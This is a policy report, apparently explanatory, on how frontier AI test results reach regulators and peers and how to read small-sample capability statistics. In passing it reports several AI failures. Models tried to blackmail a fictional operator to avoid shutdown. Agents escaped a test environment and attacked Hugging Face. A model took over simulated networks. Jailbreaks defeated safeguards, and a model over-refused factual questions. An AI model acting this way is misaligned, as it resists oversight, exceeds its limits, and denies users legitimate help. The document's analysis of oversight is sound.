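The EU's AI Act requires developers to evaluate any general-purpose model with "systemic risk", reduce the risks they find, and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that level or learning that it will. These duties also apply to models released under an open licence.

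Most leading developers intend to meet these duties by following the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and the French company Mistral have signed it. Meta declined in 2025. A developer that does not sign must still obey the Act and find another way to show that it does.

A signatory must write a Safety and Security Model Report for each model in the class and give the EU AI Office access to it by the time the model goes on the European market. The report contains:

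- a description of the model, its abilities and tendencies, and its intended uses
- the developer's reasons for considering the risks acceptable, including its safety margins and the conditions under which the reasons would no longer hold
- the methods and results of its evaluations, with random samples of the model's inputs and outputs
- a description of the safeguards
- any reports from outside evaluators

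The specimen report's two takeovers would belong in this document, along with the developer's reasons for considering release acceptable. A developer following the code in good faith would also include the five failed attempts in which the model was still making progress. The random samples let officials judge for themselves what happened in a test instead of relying on the developer's summary.

The full report is due at release, but a developer may submit it up to 15 business days later if the AI Office believes the developer is acting in good faith and has received an interim version with the main reasons for going ahead. The code also requires updates when those reasons weaken, and at least every six months for a developer's most capable models, with some exceptions. The Commission may therefore first learn of a dangerous ability when customers already have the model. The EU has no equivalent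 of the American arrangement in which officials test a model weeks before release, unless the developer offers it.

The code sets separate deadlines for reporting accidents. A developer must send a first report within two days if its model seriously disrupts critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, and ten days for a death. In July, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* says that OpenAI used the Act's procedure this summer, and links to an earlier Euractiv report that the company had notified the EU of the attack.

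### The Commission's powers and its first requests

Developers have had duties under the Act since August 2025, but the Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026. Developers of models that were on the market before the duties began have until August 2027 to comply.

The Commission can now request documents and information under Article 91. If the answers are insufficient, it can evaluate the model itself under Article 92, or appoint independent experts to do so. It can then require the developer to reduce the risk and, in an extreme case, restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission is also building its own secure test environments so that it doesn't have to rely on developers' accounts, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), which relays a report by the German technology outlet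 Heise.

The European Commission sent its first requests in August, within four weeks of gaining its investigatory powers under the EU AI Act. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets. The first went to recipients the Commission has not named, including developers of some of the most advanced models, and covered security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of models after release. The second went to more than 30 companies and covered copyright and summaries of training data. Several news reports gave only the total, so readers could easily think the Commission had questioned 30 companies about dangerous capabilities. The number asked about safety may be much smaller.

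Sources also disagree about the date of the requests. Mondaq gives 29 August, while Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives 24 August. The 24th is more likely, because the 29th was a Saturday and, according to Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026), the Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, posted about the requests that weekend.

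The requests' legal force is a little less clear than most coverage suggests. Mondaq calls such requests legally binding, but Mätzler notes that these were titled "Simple request for information". For some AI systems that the AI Office supervises, a company may ignore a simple request and risks a fine only if it gives a false answer. But general-purpose models fall under Article 91, and the Act allows fines for failing to comply with a request under that article, so a developer would be unwise to treat one as optional.

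The Commission was still reviewing replies in October, some from Chinese companies, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). A request does not imply the company has broken the law. No fine or forced withdrawal had followed by October, so the Commission's strongest powers over these models remain untested.

### California and New York

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has been in force since 1 January 2026. It applies to developers that train models with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and, when they release a new frontier model, a report that summarises their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the role of any outside evaluators. State officials see this report at the same time as the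 public. Developers may redact trade secrets and details that would endanger security, but they must explain the redactions and keep the full text for five years.

Developers give the state two other kinds of information in confidence. Large developers send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of frontier models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they propose. These summaries cover the period when a company is already using a model internally but has not released it, which the public report does not cover. All frontier developers must also report a "critical safety incident" to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

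The definition of a critical safety incident is narrow. It covers theft or alteration of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and loss of control of a model, if either causes death or injury. It also covers harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass. Catastrophic risk means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Finally, the definition covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. The takeovers in the specimen case would not qualify, because they happened on a simulated network at the evaluators' request. Nobody was hurt in the attack on Hugging Face, so even that would qualify only if the agents had deceived OpenAI in the way described above.

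Under SB 53, California's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, but the state cannot use the law to stop a release, even if the published results are alarming. A developer that honestly reports a serious danger and releases the model anyway may have complied fully, as long as it followed its own framework.

New York's RAISE Act will take effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on condition that the legislature bring it closer to California's law, which it did in 2026. The main difference for reporting is that developers will have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. Reports will go to a new office within the state's Department of Financial Services. Maximum penalties will be $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The legislature's original bill would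 have banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final law has no such ban.

### What developers promise on their own

Some developers have also promised to tell governments about dangerous findings whether or not a law requires it. Such promises can leave the developer a lot of discretion. Under its Frontier Safety Framework, for example, Google DeepMind aims to share information with the appropriate authorities if a model reaches one of the company's capability thresholds and poses an unmitigated and material risk to overall public safety. The information may include model details, evaluation results and plans for reducing the risk.

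Google DeepMind makes every judgement in that process. It decides whether the model has reached the threshold, whether its safeguards have dealt with the risk, and whether the remaining risk is "material". It then chooses which authority to tell and judges whether sharing would help the development of safe AI. The framework sets no deadline, and it uses "aims to" instead of "will", which makes the commitment to share weaker.

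Suppose Google DeepMind had built the model in the specimen report. The company could conclude that control of a small, undefended network fell short of its cyber threshold, or that its filters made the risk acceptable. In either case, its promise would not require it to notify any government, and an outsider could hardly show that it had broken that promise. The promise still has some value, because employees can cite it when they argue for disclosure, and it covers countries without a reporting law. But officials should not assume that the company found nothing just because it didn't notify them.

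The White House Accord of September 2026 adds promises about internal controls and auditors, with the first due by 31 December, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

### The routes compared

| Route | What officials receive | When | Who receives it | Compulsory? | What the government may then do |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI agreements | The model, often with reduced safeguards | Before and after release | CAISI (now CAISSI) | No | Test it, and warn the developer and other agencies |
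| US guidance on control incidents | Reports of incidents and near-misses | No fixed deadline | CAISSI and the NSA | No | No new powers |
| Executive Order 14409 | Access to a covered frontier model | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners | The federal government; the NSA's director decides on designation | No | Help choose trusted partners; no power under the order to block release |
| EU Model Report | Evaluation methods and results, safeguards, reasons for release | By release, or up to 15 business days later with an interim report | EU AI Office | For signatories of the code; others must show compliance with the Act in another way | Ask for more, test the model, fine the developer, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model |
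| EU information request | Whatever documents and answers the Commission specifies | By the date in the request | European Commission, through the AI Office | Fines possible for failing to comply | The same as for a Model Report |
| California SB 53 | Public risk summary; confidential summaries on internal use; incident reports | At release; every three months or on another agreed schedule; within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at risk | The public; Office of Emergency Services | Yes | Seek up to $1 million per violation; no power to block release |
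| New York RAISE Act | Incident reports, besides published safety information | Within 72 hours, from 1 January 2027 | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Yes, from that date | Seek up to $1 million, then $3 million; no power to block release |
| Google DeepMind's promise | Possibly model details, test results and plans for reducing the risk | No deadline | Authorities that the company considers appropriate | No | Depends on the country's laws |

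## Sharing results between governments and between developers

A government with a test result has to decide which other governments should see it, and the developer has to decide whether to tell its rivals. Both kinds of sharing are mostly voluntary, so the sender weighs what the recipient could do with the result against what might happen if it leaked.

### Choosing what to pass on

Some parts of a test result are much riskier to share than others, so the sender has to decide on each part separately.

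*Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (Thurnherr, 2025) proposes a way for the British and American AI safety institutes to decide what to share with the rest of the international network. An institute first considers whether sharing would do any good, such as building trust or helping other institutes do better work. If so, it checks whether the information could include sensitive research or a company's proprietary information, and whether a leak could advance AI capabilities or harm national security. If the answer to both is no, the institute shares the information by default. If either answer is a clear yes, it withholds the information from the network, though it might still give it to one trusted ally. It decides unclear cases individually.

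Her own provisional sorting is as follows:

- **Share:** standards for evaluating models and managing risk, testing software, definitions of an AI incident, and lessons about running an institute.
- **Decide case by case:** detailed evaluation methods, preliminary research, forecasts of future abilities, and evaluation results once the model is on the market.
- **Withhold:** evaluation results before release, access to unreleased models, detailed reports of cyber incidents at developers, and trade secrets such as model weights.

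So an evaluation result moves from "withhold" to "case by case" when the model is released. Thurnherr's main reason is that the institutes depend on developers' goodwill. A company that fears a leak to its competitors may stop cooperating with an institute that cannot compel it. She accepts that the answer would change if the institutes gained legal powers. She also accepts that her categories are too broad, since results on some topics may be much more sensitive than results on others.

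The release date is a poor cutoff for sharing results on cyber abilities. An ally that learns of a new hacking ability only after release has missed the chance to repair its own systems beforehand. Some models also have no public release date, because the developer gives them only to selected customers.

The table below applies Thurnherr's questions to the parts of an evaluation report, adds recipients outside the network, and accounts for the risk of spoiling the test.

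| What the sender has | Public | Other developers | Allied governments | Rival states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headline finding | Share at release. Earlier publication could expose trade secrets, such as an unannounced product | Share, because their models may soon have the same ability. Leave out trade secrets | Share early and in confidence, so that they can prepare. Classification may limit the detail | Case by case. A warning may prevent an accident, but classified details could show what officials are able to detect |
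| Method | Share the outline. Withhold elicitation techniques that would help misuse | Share enough to repeat the test, with limits on use to protect trade secrets | Share in full unless part of it is classified | Share general standards only. Elicitation techniques could help misuse |
| Test items | Publish a few examples. Publishing the rest would spoil the test | Withhold the items used for scoring, because training on them would spoil the test | Share under strict controls, so that they can repeat the test | Withhold. Disclosure could spoil the test and reveal classified interests |
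| Transcripts | Short extracts, without steps that would help misuse | Case by case, because they can reveal trade secrets about how the model works | Case by case, with the developer's trade secrets removed if necessary | Withhold, because of misuse and trade secrets |
| Vulnerabilities found | Share after repair. Earlier publication invites misuse | Share with those who have the same weakness, and with others after repair to limit misuse | Share quickly if their systems are exposed. Classification may cause delay | Withhold until repair, because of misuse, unless the flaw endangers both sides now |
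| Model access | The released version only, because of misuse | The released version, or more by agreement. Trade secrets are the main obstacle | Case by case, with the developer's consent and protection against theft of trade secrets | Withhold anything beyond the released version, because of misuse and classification |

"Vulnerabilities" here means both methods of bypassing a model's safeguards and flaws the model finds in other people's software. The software's owner should hear about a flaw before anyone else on the list.

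In the example case, the evaluator could report at release that the model took over the test network in two of ten attempts. It could tell other developers how to test for the same ability without giving them the network. An allied institute could borrow the network to repeat the test, but a rival state would get at most a warning that models with this ability now exist.

### Sharing between allies

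In April 2024 Britain and the United States agreed to develop tests together, exchange staff and share information about models. Their institutes tested OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release, and published the results in November and December, after both models were released. They reported that publicly available jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's refusals) defeated Claude's built-in safeguards in most cases. The developers gave both institutes access to the models, so neither relied on the other government for it.

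The wider international network exchanges methods and runs joint exercises, while each member decides which models to test and what to publish. At the network's first meeting, members promised to share results from domestic evaluations, but only "as appropriate", so a country whose institute has no access to a developer is not entitled to another member's findings. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, had expected a larger role for the network, with its members' institutes conducting most of the independent evaluations of new frontier models, and thought it could grow into an international agency like the one for nuclear energy.

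Even Britain found in September 2026 that its access to new models depended on Washington. Politico reported on 24 September that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to UK AISI until American officials had reviewed them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, according to the Indian newspaper Mint. A British official confirmed it in a Bloomberg report carried by Business Standard.

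A senior US official told Politico that the government wanted to secure US systems before partners received the models. The official added that the companies were American and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. The British government played down the effect, saying that UK AISI was still working closely with the US government, OpenAI and Anthropic, and that no country could tackle the risks alone.

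UK AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged in a letter to a parliamentary committee earlier in September that the institute had not received Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic had said that the model was available only to a set of American organisations. Mint interpreted this as Anthropic following the White House's request. That is plausible, but Anthropic did not give it as the reason.

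By contrast, UK AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release. That fits the American official's account if US officials had already finished their own review. Otherwise, the policy was newer or less consistent than the official claimed. Bloomberg did describe the policy as a change.

*OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) linked the request to Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which the two companies launched on 22 September. UK AISI could presumably test the public versions of these models. But it would have lost the chance to test them before launch, when a finding can still change the release, and probably access to any versions with reduced safeguards.

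There is a reasonable case for a short American head start. Many of the systems attackers would target are in the United States, and each additional organisation with access to an unreleased model increases the risk of theft. But British hospitals and banks use much of the same software and need time to repair it too. The United States would also lose useful evidence by shutting out UK AISI, which has several times the budget of the American centre. A review with a fixed deadline would have kept most of the security benefit with less harm to Britain, but the reports of the request mention no deadline.

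The American government appears to have dropped the request within three weeks. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) relayed a Telegraph report on 11 October that developers could again give UK AISI early access without coming into conflict with the administration. The next day Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that the institute was evaluating the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The Telegraph wrote that Narayan had lobbied for the reversal. According to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*, he credited a recent summit with King Charles III for bringing ministers and technology executives together.

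The public evidence for the reversal comes mostly from British sources, and the White House did not immediately respond to Reuters. Narayan's one named example is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the reported request concerned OpenAI and Anthropic, not Google. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* notes that he did not list every model under evaluation, so Mythos 5.1 may or may not have been among them. He said he was confident about access to the latest models but warned that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". Anyone relying on UK AISI as a check on a release should therefore ask whether and when it had access to that model.

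### When the recipient may not pass a result on

Intelligence services share secrets on the condition that the recipient doesn't pass them on without the supplier's consent. American agencies call this originator control and mark such documents ORCON. The British call it the control principle.

Suppose Britain sends the United States a report on a planned attack. American officials can use it for the agreed purpose, but they must ask Britain before showing it to Australia, publishing it or using it in court. Britain can agree, refuse, or supply a shorter version that omits how it obtained the information. An ORCON (originator-controlled) marking can also stop one American agency from forwarding the report to another. The main penalty for breaking the rule is that the supplier may share less in future.

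The British government made this argument in the case of Binyam Mohamed, a former detainee at Guantánamo Bay. It opposed publishing seven paragraphs that summarised American intelligence about his treatment, because it feared that the United States would share less. In 2010 the Court of Appeal took the control principle seriously but ordered publication, because an American court had already made the substance of the allegations public.

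AI test results come under such a rule only if a government marks them accordingly or writes the condition into an agreement. If UK AISI sent the American centre a finding about an OpenAI model on these terms, the centre could use it to check that model. But it would need British consent before warning Anthropic, whose model might have the same ability, or telling Japan's institute.

It may also be unclear who the originator of a result is. UK AISI ran the test, but OpenAI supplied the model and perhaps confidential details of its safeguards, and an American agency may have supplied a classified task. If each can refuse to share the result, the most cautious party decides what everyone else learns. A developer could use its veto to keep an embarrassing finding from other governments.

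The rule can also make evidence look stronger than it is. If the British and American governments each warn Australia about the same test, but neither may reveal the source, Australian officials could mistake one finding for two independent ones.

Still, without such a condition an institute might share nothing at all, which would usually be worse. Governments could avoid most of the trouble if, before a test starts, they name the originator, prepare a short version for wider distribution, and agree that a warning may go out without consent if there is immediate danger and the originator has not answered within, say, 24 hours. In the example case, the short version might contain only a warning that a new model can take over small, undefended networks, and a list of the common weaknesses owners should repair.

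### The incident channel between the United States and China

Rival governments are unlikely to exchange detailed test results, but they have a reason to warn each other about accidents. If an American company's AI agent escaped from a test and broke into a Chinese network, officials in Beijing could mistake the break-in for a deliberate attack.

After President Trump met President Xi Jinping in Washington in September 2026, both governments announced a "bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents and a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements. They are almost identical, except that the White House uses "SI", for "super intelligence", where the Chinese text uses "AI". Some commentators compared the channel to the Cold War hotline.

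The announcements left out details that would make the channel useful. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel, or what each side would tell the other. The channel is for incidents, so it does not appear to cover a dangerous ability that a developer discovers in a test. Neither government would have to tell the other about the takeovers in the specimen report. The announcements also did not promise access to models or commit either country to stop anything.

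The separate dialogue is more relevant to evaluation. In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). In the table above, this would count as sharing general methods but not findings.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen later that month. In an interview afterwards, Bessent emphasised a military agreement, saying the two leaders had agreed that no major military operation should start without human involvement, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* adds that no written statement from the talks included this agreement. In the same interview, Bessent alleged that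 "dangerous" Chinese models were being used in cyberattacks and argued that American developers had to keep their lead, so there is little sign that either side is ready to share evaluation results.

A government willing to use the channel might still have nothing to send. *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco*, an article in the Slovenian newspaper *Delo*, argues that leading companies in both countries do not currently give officials the information the channel needs. In the United States, only state laws require developers to report, and those reports go to state offices. A White House task force said on 9 October that developers must report security incidents, but the article notes that the task force is not a regulator.

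China's government has more power over its companies, but it divides responsibility for AI among several agencies, some of which lack technical staff. According to Delo, many of the best-qualified experts work at private research institutes that cannot demand access to a company's models. Chinese officials have visited developers to discuss limiting the release of the most advanced models, but China has no single body that specialises in AI safety. An American official who calls about an incident might therefore reach someone who knows less about it than the company does.

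Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, argue that the US and Chinese governments need a habit of talking before a crisis comes. Regular test messages would help build that habit. They could also show whether each side can quickly find someone who understands an incident, which matters more than the communication line.

### The Frontier Model Forum agreement

Developers can act on some findings faster than governments can. If one company discovers a prompt that gets past its safeguards, the same prompt may already work on a rival's model.

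The main arrangement for such warnings is a voluntary agreement that the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, signed in March 2025. The forum's members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. xAI and the Chinese developers are not on the list. Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* gives three categories of information that the agreement covers:

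- **Vulnerabilities, weaknesses and exploitable flaws**, such as jailbreaks or attempts to corrupt a model's training data.
- **Threats**, such as signs that a particular group is trying to steal or manipulate a model.
- **Capabilities of concern**, meaning abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as help with chemical or biological weapons, offensive hacking, or acting autonomously.

The specimen report's takeovers belong in the third category. Another member could use the finding to design a test for its own model or improve its safeguards. The agreement lets recipients use findings only for such purposes, which also include safety research and preparing for incidents. This limit would be hard to police, because a harness that improves a model's hacking may also improve its programming, and engineers who learn how the harness works will keep that knowledge.

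The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) distinguishes information sharing from incident reporting and incident response. Information sharing is a continuing exchange meant to prevent harm. Incident reporting is a formal notice to an authority after an event that meets a set definition, usually because a law requires it. Incident response is containing an incident and repairing the damage. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, stopping the agents was incident response, and notifying the EU was incident reporting. Telling other developers how the agents had escaped, so that they could check their own test environments, would count as information sharing.

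The distinction affects how governments should write reporting laws. The forum warns that companies will share less with one another if sharing triggers a legal duty to report. It prefers voluntary channels for near-misses, narrow definitions for compulsory reports, and deadlines that allow time for analysis. These recommendations also suit its members, who would have to comply with the laws. The concern is still reasonable, but a law can avoid the problem by basing the duty to report on how serious an event was, whether or not the company has told its rivals.

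The forum says that the first year of sharing led to concrete safety improvements at its members, but it does not name any in its May 2026 brief. Outsiders therefore have little basis for judging how well the agreement works. Because the agreement is voluntary, a member's rivals may not know about its worst test results.

### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's models. Each gave the other access through its ordinary programming interface and relaxed some of the external filters that would have interfered with the tests. They published their findings on 27 August.

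Anthropic tested OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, mostly for tendencies such as flattering users, helping with misuse and undermining human oversight. It found that o3 behaved as well as or better than its own models overall. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were much more willing to cooperate with simulated misuse, including requests for help with biological weapons. Models from both companies sometimes tried to blackmail a fictional operator to avoid being shut down.

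OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Both were very good at following a developer's instructions when a user tried to override them, but did worse than o3 and o4-mini on jailbreak tests. Without internet access, the Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of difficult factual questions. OpenAI's reasoning models answered more often but also made more false statements.

These results are hard to use as a ranking because each company knew its own models better than the other's and had designed its tests around its own concerns. Both companies cautioned against exact comparisons. All the models were already public, and the tests mostly measured behaviour rather than dangerous abilities, so the results could not have informed a release decision.

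The exercise is more useful as a precedent, because Anthropic and OpenAI each let a direct competitor look for faults in its models and publish the results, including unflattering ones. Anthropic cut off OpenAI's general access to Claude that August, alleging a breach of its terms of service, but said it would keep allowing access for safety evaluations. A developer can therefore separate access for testing from access for commercial use. Letting a competitor test an unreleased model would be more valuable for safety but would reveal much more to that competitor.

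### Competition law

Competition law limits what developers can tell each other. Section 1 of the US Sherman Act and Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibit companies from making agreements that restrict competition. Exchanging commercially sensitive information can be evidence of such an agreement, and in the EU the exchange can itself break the law. Sharing prices or future product plans is particularly risky.

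A competitor can learn from an unreleased model's test results that a launch is close and how good the product will be, even if the results look purely technical. The competitor might then delay its own model or change its price, which is the kind of coordination that competition law is meant to prevent.

Sharing for security purposes is usually easier to defend under antitrust law. In 2014 the US Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said that properly designed exchanges of cyber threat information were unlikely to raise antitrust concerns, because this information is typically technical, unlike prices or business plans. That reasoning applies well to a newly discovered jailbreak but less well to a capability finding, because a model's ability to work through a long network attack may also be a selling point.

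The Frontier Model Forum says it has built legal and technical arrangements to protect intellectual property and comply with antitrust law. Companies can reduce these risks further by sending information through a neutral body, restricting it to safety staff and removing commercial details. An agreement to delay releases together would raise a harder legal question, because it would directly affect what customers can buy.

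In the example case, the developer could tell the other members that its model had taken over a small, undefended network and describe the kind of test that revealed this. It should leave out the price and its plan to launch in four weeks.

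## What a small number of test runs can show

A model may complete a task on one attempt and fail on the next, even when the evaluators change nothing. Ten attempts therefore give only an estimate of how often the model would succeed over thousands. Sampling error is the difference between this estimate and the true rate, and a reader can work out its likely size from the number of attempts and successes.

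This calculation only accounts for luck. If weak elicitation held the model back in every attempt, more attempts will make the score more precise, but it will still be too low.

### Three successes in ten, and six in ten

Claude Mythos Preview completed UK AISI's 32-step network attack in three of ten attempts, and a newer version completed it in six. The usual way to express sampling error is a 95% confidence interval. If evaluators kept repeating the whole test and calculated an interval each time, at least 95% of those intervals would include the true success rate. For three successes in ten, the exact interval is about 7% to 65%. A model with a true rate of 7% would have a 2.5% chance of succeeding three or more times, and one with a true rate of 65% would have a 2.5% chance of succeeding three times or fewer. For six successes in ten, the interval is about 26% to 88%.

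Overlapping intervals don't settle whether two rates differ, so it is better to compare the results directly with Fisher's exact test. Together, the two versions succeeded in nine of 20 attempts. If both were equally good, a split at least as uneven as three and six would occur by chance about 37% of the time. Researchers usually want this probability, the p-value, to be below 5% before they claim a difference.

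The attempts prove that Mythos Preview can do the task, since a model can't complete 32 steps by luck. There were too few attempts to establish whether the newer version is better or the two are equally good. For someone who began with no opinion about either version's success rate, the results make it about 90% likely that the newer version's rate is higher. That may well justify a precaution, even though it falls short of the usual standard for a published claim. With 30 attempts per version and the same proportions of successes, the p-value would have been about 4%. Evaluators would need between 40 and 50 attempts per version to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between true success rates of 30% and 60%.

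According to UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also completed the attack in three of ten attempts. This gives it the same interval as the first Mythos Preview, but the two models' true success rates could still be quite different.

Partial progress gives more information than a count of successes, because two failed attempts may have stopped at step 5 and step 30. UK AISI therefore also plots the average number of steps each model completed. The shaded bands on its charts show the range between the worst and best attempts, not confidence intervals. As evaluators add attempts, this range can widen but not narrow, whereas a confidence interval tends to narrow. Some older models had 15 attempts with a budget of up to 10 million tokens but only five with a budget of up to 100 million, so their results on the right-hand side of the chart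 are less certain.

Reports should also state how they calculated an interval. The specimen report's interval of 6% to 51% for two successes in ten uses an approximation called the Wilson method. The exact method gives 2.5% to 56%. Both methods are reasonable, but someone comparing two reports could mistake a difference in method for a difference between the models.

### How many failures a rule-out needs

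One success can prove that a model has an ability, but a rule-out (a finding that a model lacks a capability, strong enough to act on) needs a long series of failures. Suppose the true success rate is *p*. The chance that the model fails *n* times in a row is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The highest rate that remains plausible is the one at which this chance falls to 5%:

*p* = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/*n*</sup>, or roughly 3/*n*

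If a model fails all ten test runs, its true success rate could still be as high as 26%, and if it fails all 100, the rate could be as high as 3%. These are one-sided limits. The two-sided interval used above for three and six successes would give 31% for ten failures.

Even a low success rate can be useful to an attacker who can try repeatedly. A model that succeeds 1% of the time has a 63% chance of at least one success in 100 attempts. The table shows the same calculation for the highest success rate that is still plausible after each series of failures.

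| Failed test runs, with no success | Highest plausible success rate | Attacker's chance of at least one success in 10 attempts | In 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 95% | over 99.9% |
| 100 | 3% | 26% | 95% |
| 300 | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3% | 26% |

Even if every test run failed, an attacker who makes as many attempts as the evaluators did could still have up to a 95% chance of success. To show that an attacker's chance of success is below 1%, evaluators need about 300 failed runs for each attempt the attacker can make. At the specimen report's price of $900 per run, 300 runs would cost $270,000 and cover only an attacker who tries once.

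These figures assume that attempts are independent, like coin tosses, which is only partly true. In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third of the tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If a model lacks knowledge that a task requires, an attacker gains little by repeating the attempt. But 1,000 failures on one network are also weak evidence about a different network where that knowledge isn't necessary. Evaluators who want to rule out a capability therefore need many different tasks as well as many runs. Some attackers are also limited in how often they can try, for example because a failed break-in sets off an alarm or a failed laboratory procedure wastes weeks.

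A result that rules out a capability also applies only to the version tested. In April, UK AISI reported that Mythos Preview could not complete Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on industrial control systems. The institute warned that this did not show the model was bad at such attacks, because the model had got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network. By May, a newer version had completed Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts.

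### When the interval includes the threshold

A capability threshold is easy to apply when the whole confidence interval lies on one side of it. Suppose a developer has promised to restrict any model that can take over a small network in more than 10% of attempts. In the specimen report, the model succeeded in two of ten attempts, which gives an exact interval of 2.5% to 56%, so it could be on either side of the threshold. With 20 successes in 100 attempts, the interval would be 13% to 29%, and the developer could conclude the model had crossed the threshold.

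Additional runs don't always help, as METR's estimate for an early version of Mythos Preview shows. METR put the model's 50% time horizon at at least 16 hours, with a confidence interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. To calculate a horizon, METR runs each task six times, fits a curve that predicts success from the task's length, and finds where the curve falls to 50%. If a model completes nearly all the tasks, the curve reaches 50% beyond the longest ones, where there is little or no data. Small changes in the results can then move the estimate by many hours. METR needed longer tasks, and more runs of the short ones would not have replaced them.

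The bottom of the interval is 8.5 hours. The 16 hours in "at least 16 hours" is the point above which METR considers its measurements unreliable with its current tasks, not the lower bound. The estimate would therefore support the claim that the model had crossed a threshold of eight hours, but not a conclusion about whether it had crossed one of 24 hours. It also could not safely show that the model was below a threshold of 60 hours, even though the interval ends at 55, because the top of the interval depends on the unreliable part of the scale.

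UK AISI had a similar problem with its own measure of cyber time horizons. Only six of its tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt. Even if those six were a random sample of long cyber tasks, the model might be able to do as few as 61% of such tasks, and running the same six again would not change that figure.

A developer should decide in advance what it will do if the interval around its estimate includes the threshold. A small sample gives a wide interval, so a developer that has to act only when the whole interval is above the threshold benefits from running few tests. If it may release the model only when the whole interval is below the threshold, it has a reason to run more. The better rule depends on how bad it would be to release an unsafe model compared with holding back a safe one.

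### False alarms when there are many tests

Suppose a developer compares a new model with its predecessor on 20 dangerous capabilities and treats any increase with a p-value below 5% as an alarm. If no capability has changed, each comparison has a 5% chance of a false alarm. For independent tests, the chance of no false alarms is 0.95<sup>20</sup>, or 36%, so the chance of at least one is 64%. That chance is usually lower when results tend to rise and fall together.

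The same arithmetic applies to reassuring results. If a developer calculates a 95% upper limit for each of 20 capabilities, the chance that at least one true rate is above its limit can be as high as 64%. A decision-maker who sees 20 reassuring results should not assume that all of them are right.

The simplest remedy for false alarms, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. Each of the 20 comparisons would then need a p-value below 0.25%. But this makes real increases much harder to detect, which is a bad tradeoff when the danger is severe. If the old model failed all ten attempts at a task, the new model would need eight successes in ten to trigger an alarm, compared with five if this were the only test.

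It is usually better to treat an alarm as a reason to repeat that test. A false alarm has only a 5% chance of happening again, which brings the overall chance of a false alarm across 20 capabilities back to about 5%. The developer can run more attempts in the second round because it repeats only the tests that raised an alarm. It should judge the new attempts on their own, because it singled out the original ones for their unusually high scores.

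Evaluators should not ignore a single takeover of a test network, even if they ran many other tests. Corrections for multiple testing account for differences that chance could produce, but a model that lacks the ability to complete a long attack will not do so by chance. The evaluators should still check the logs for a fault in the test.

### The laboratory trial of 2025

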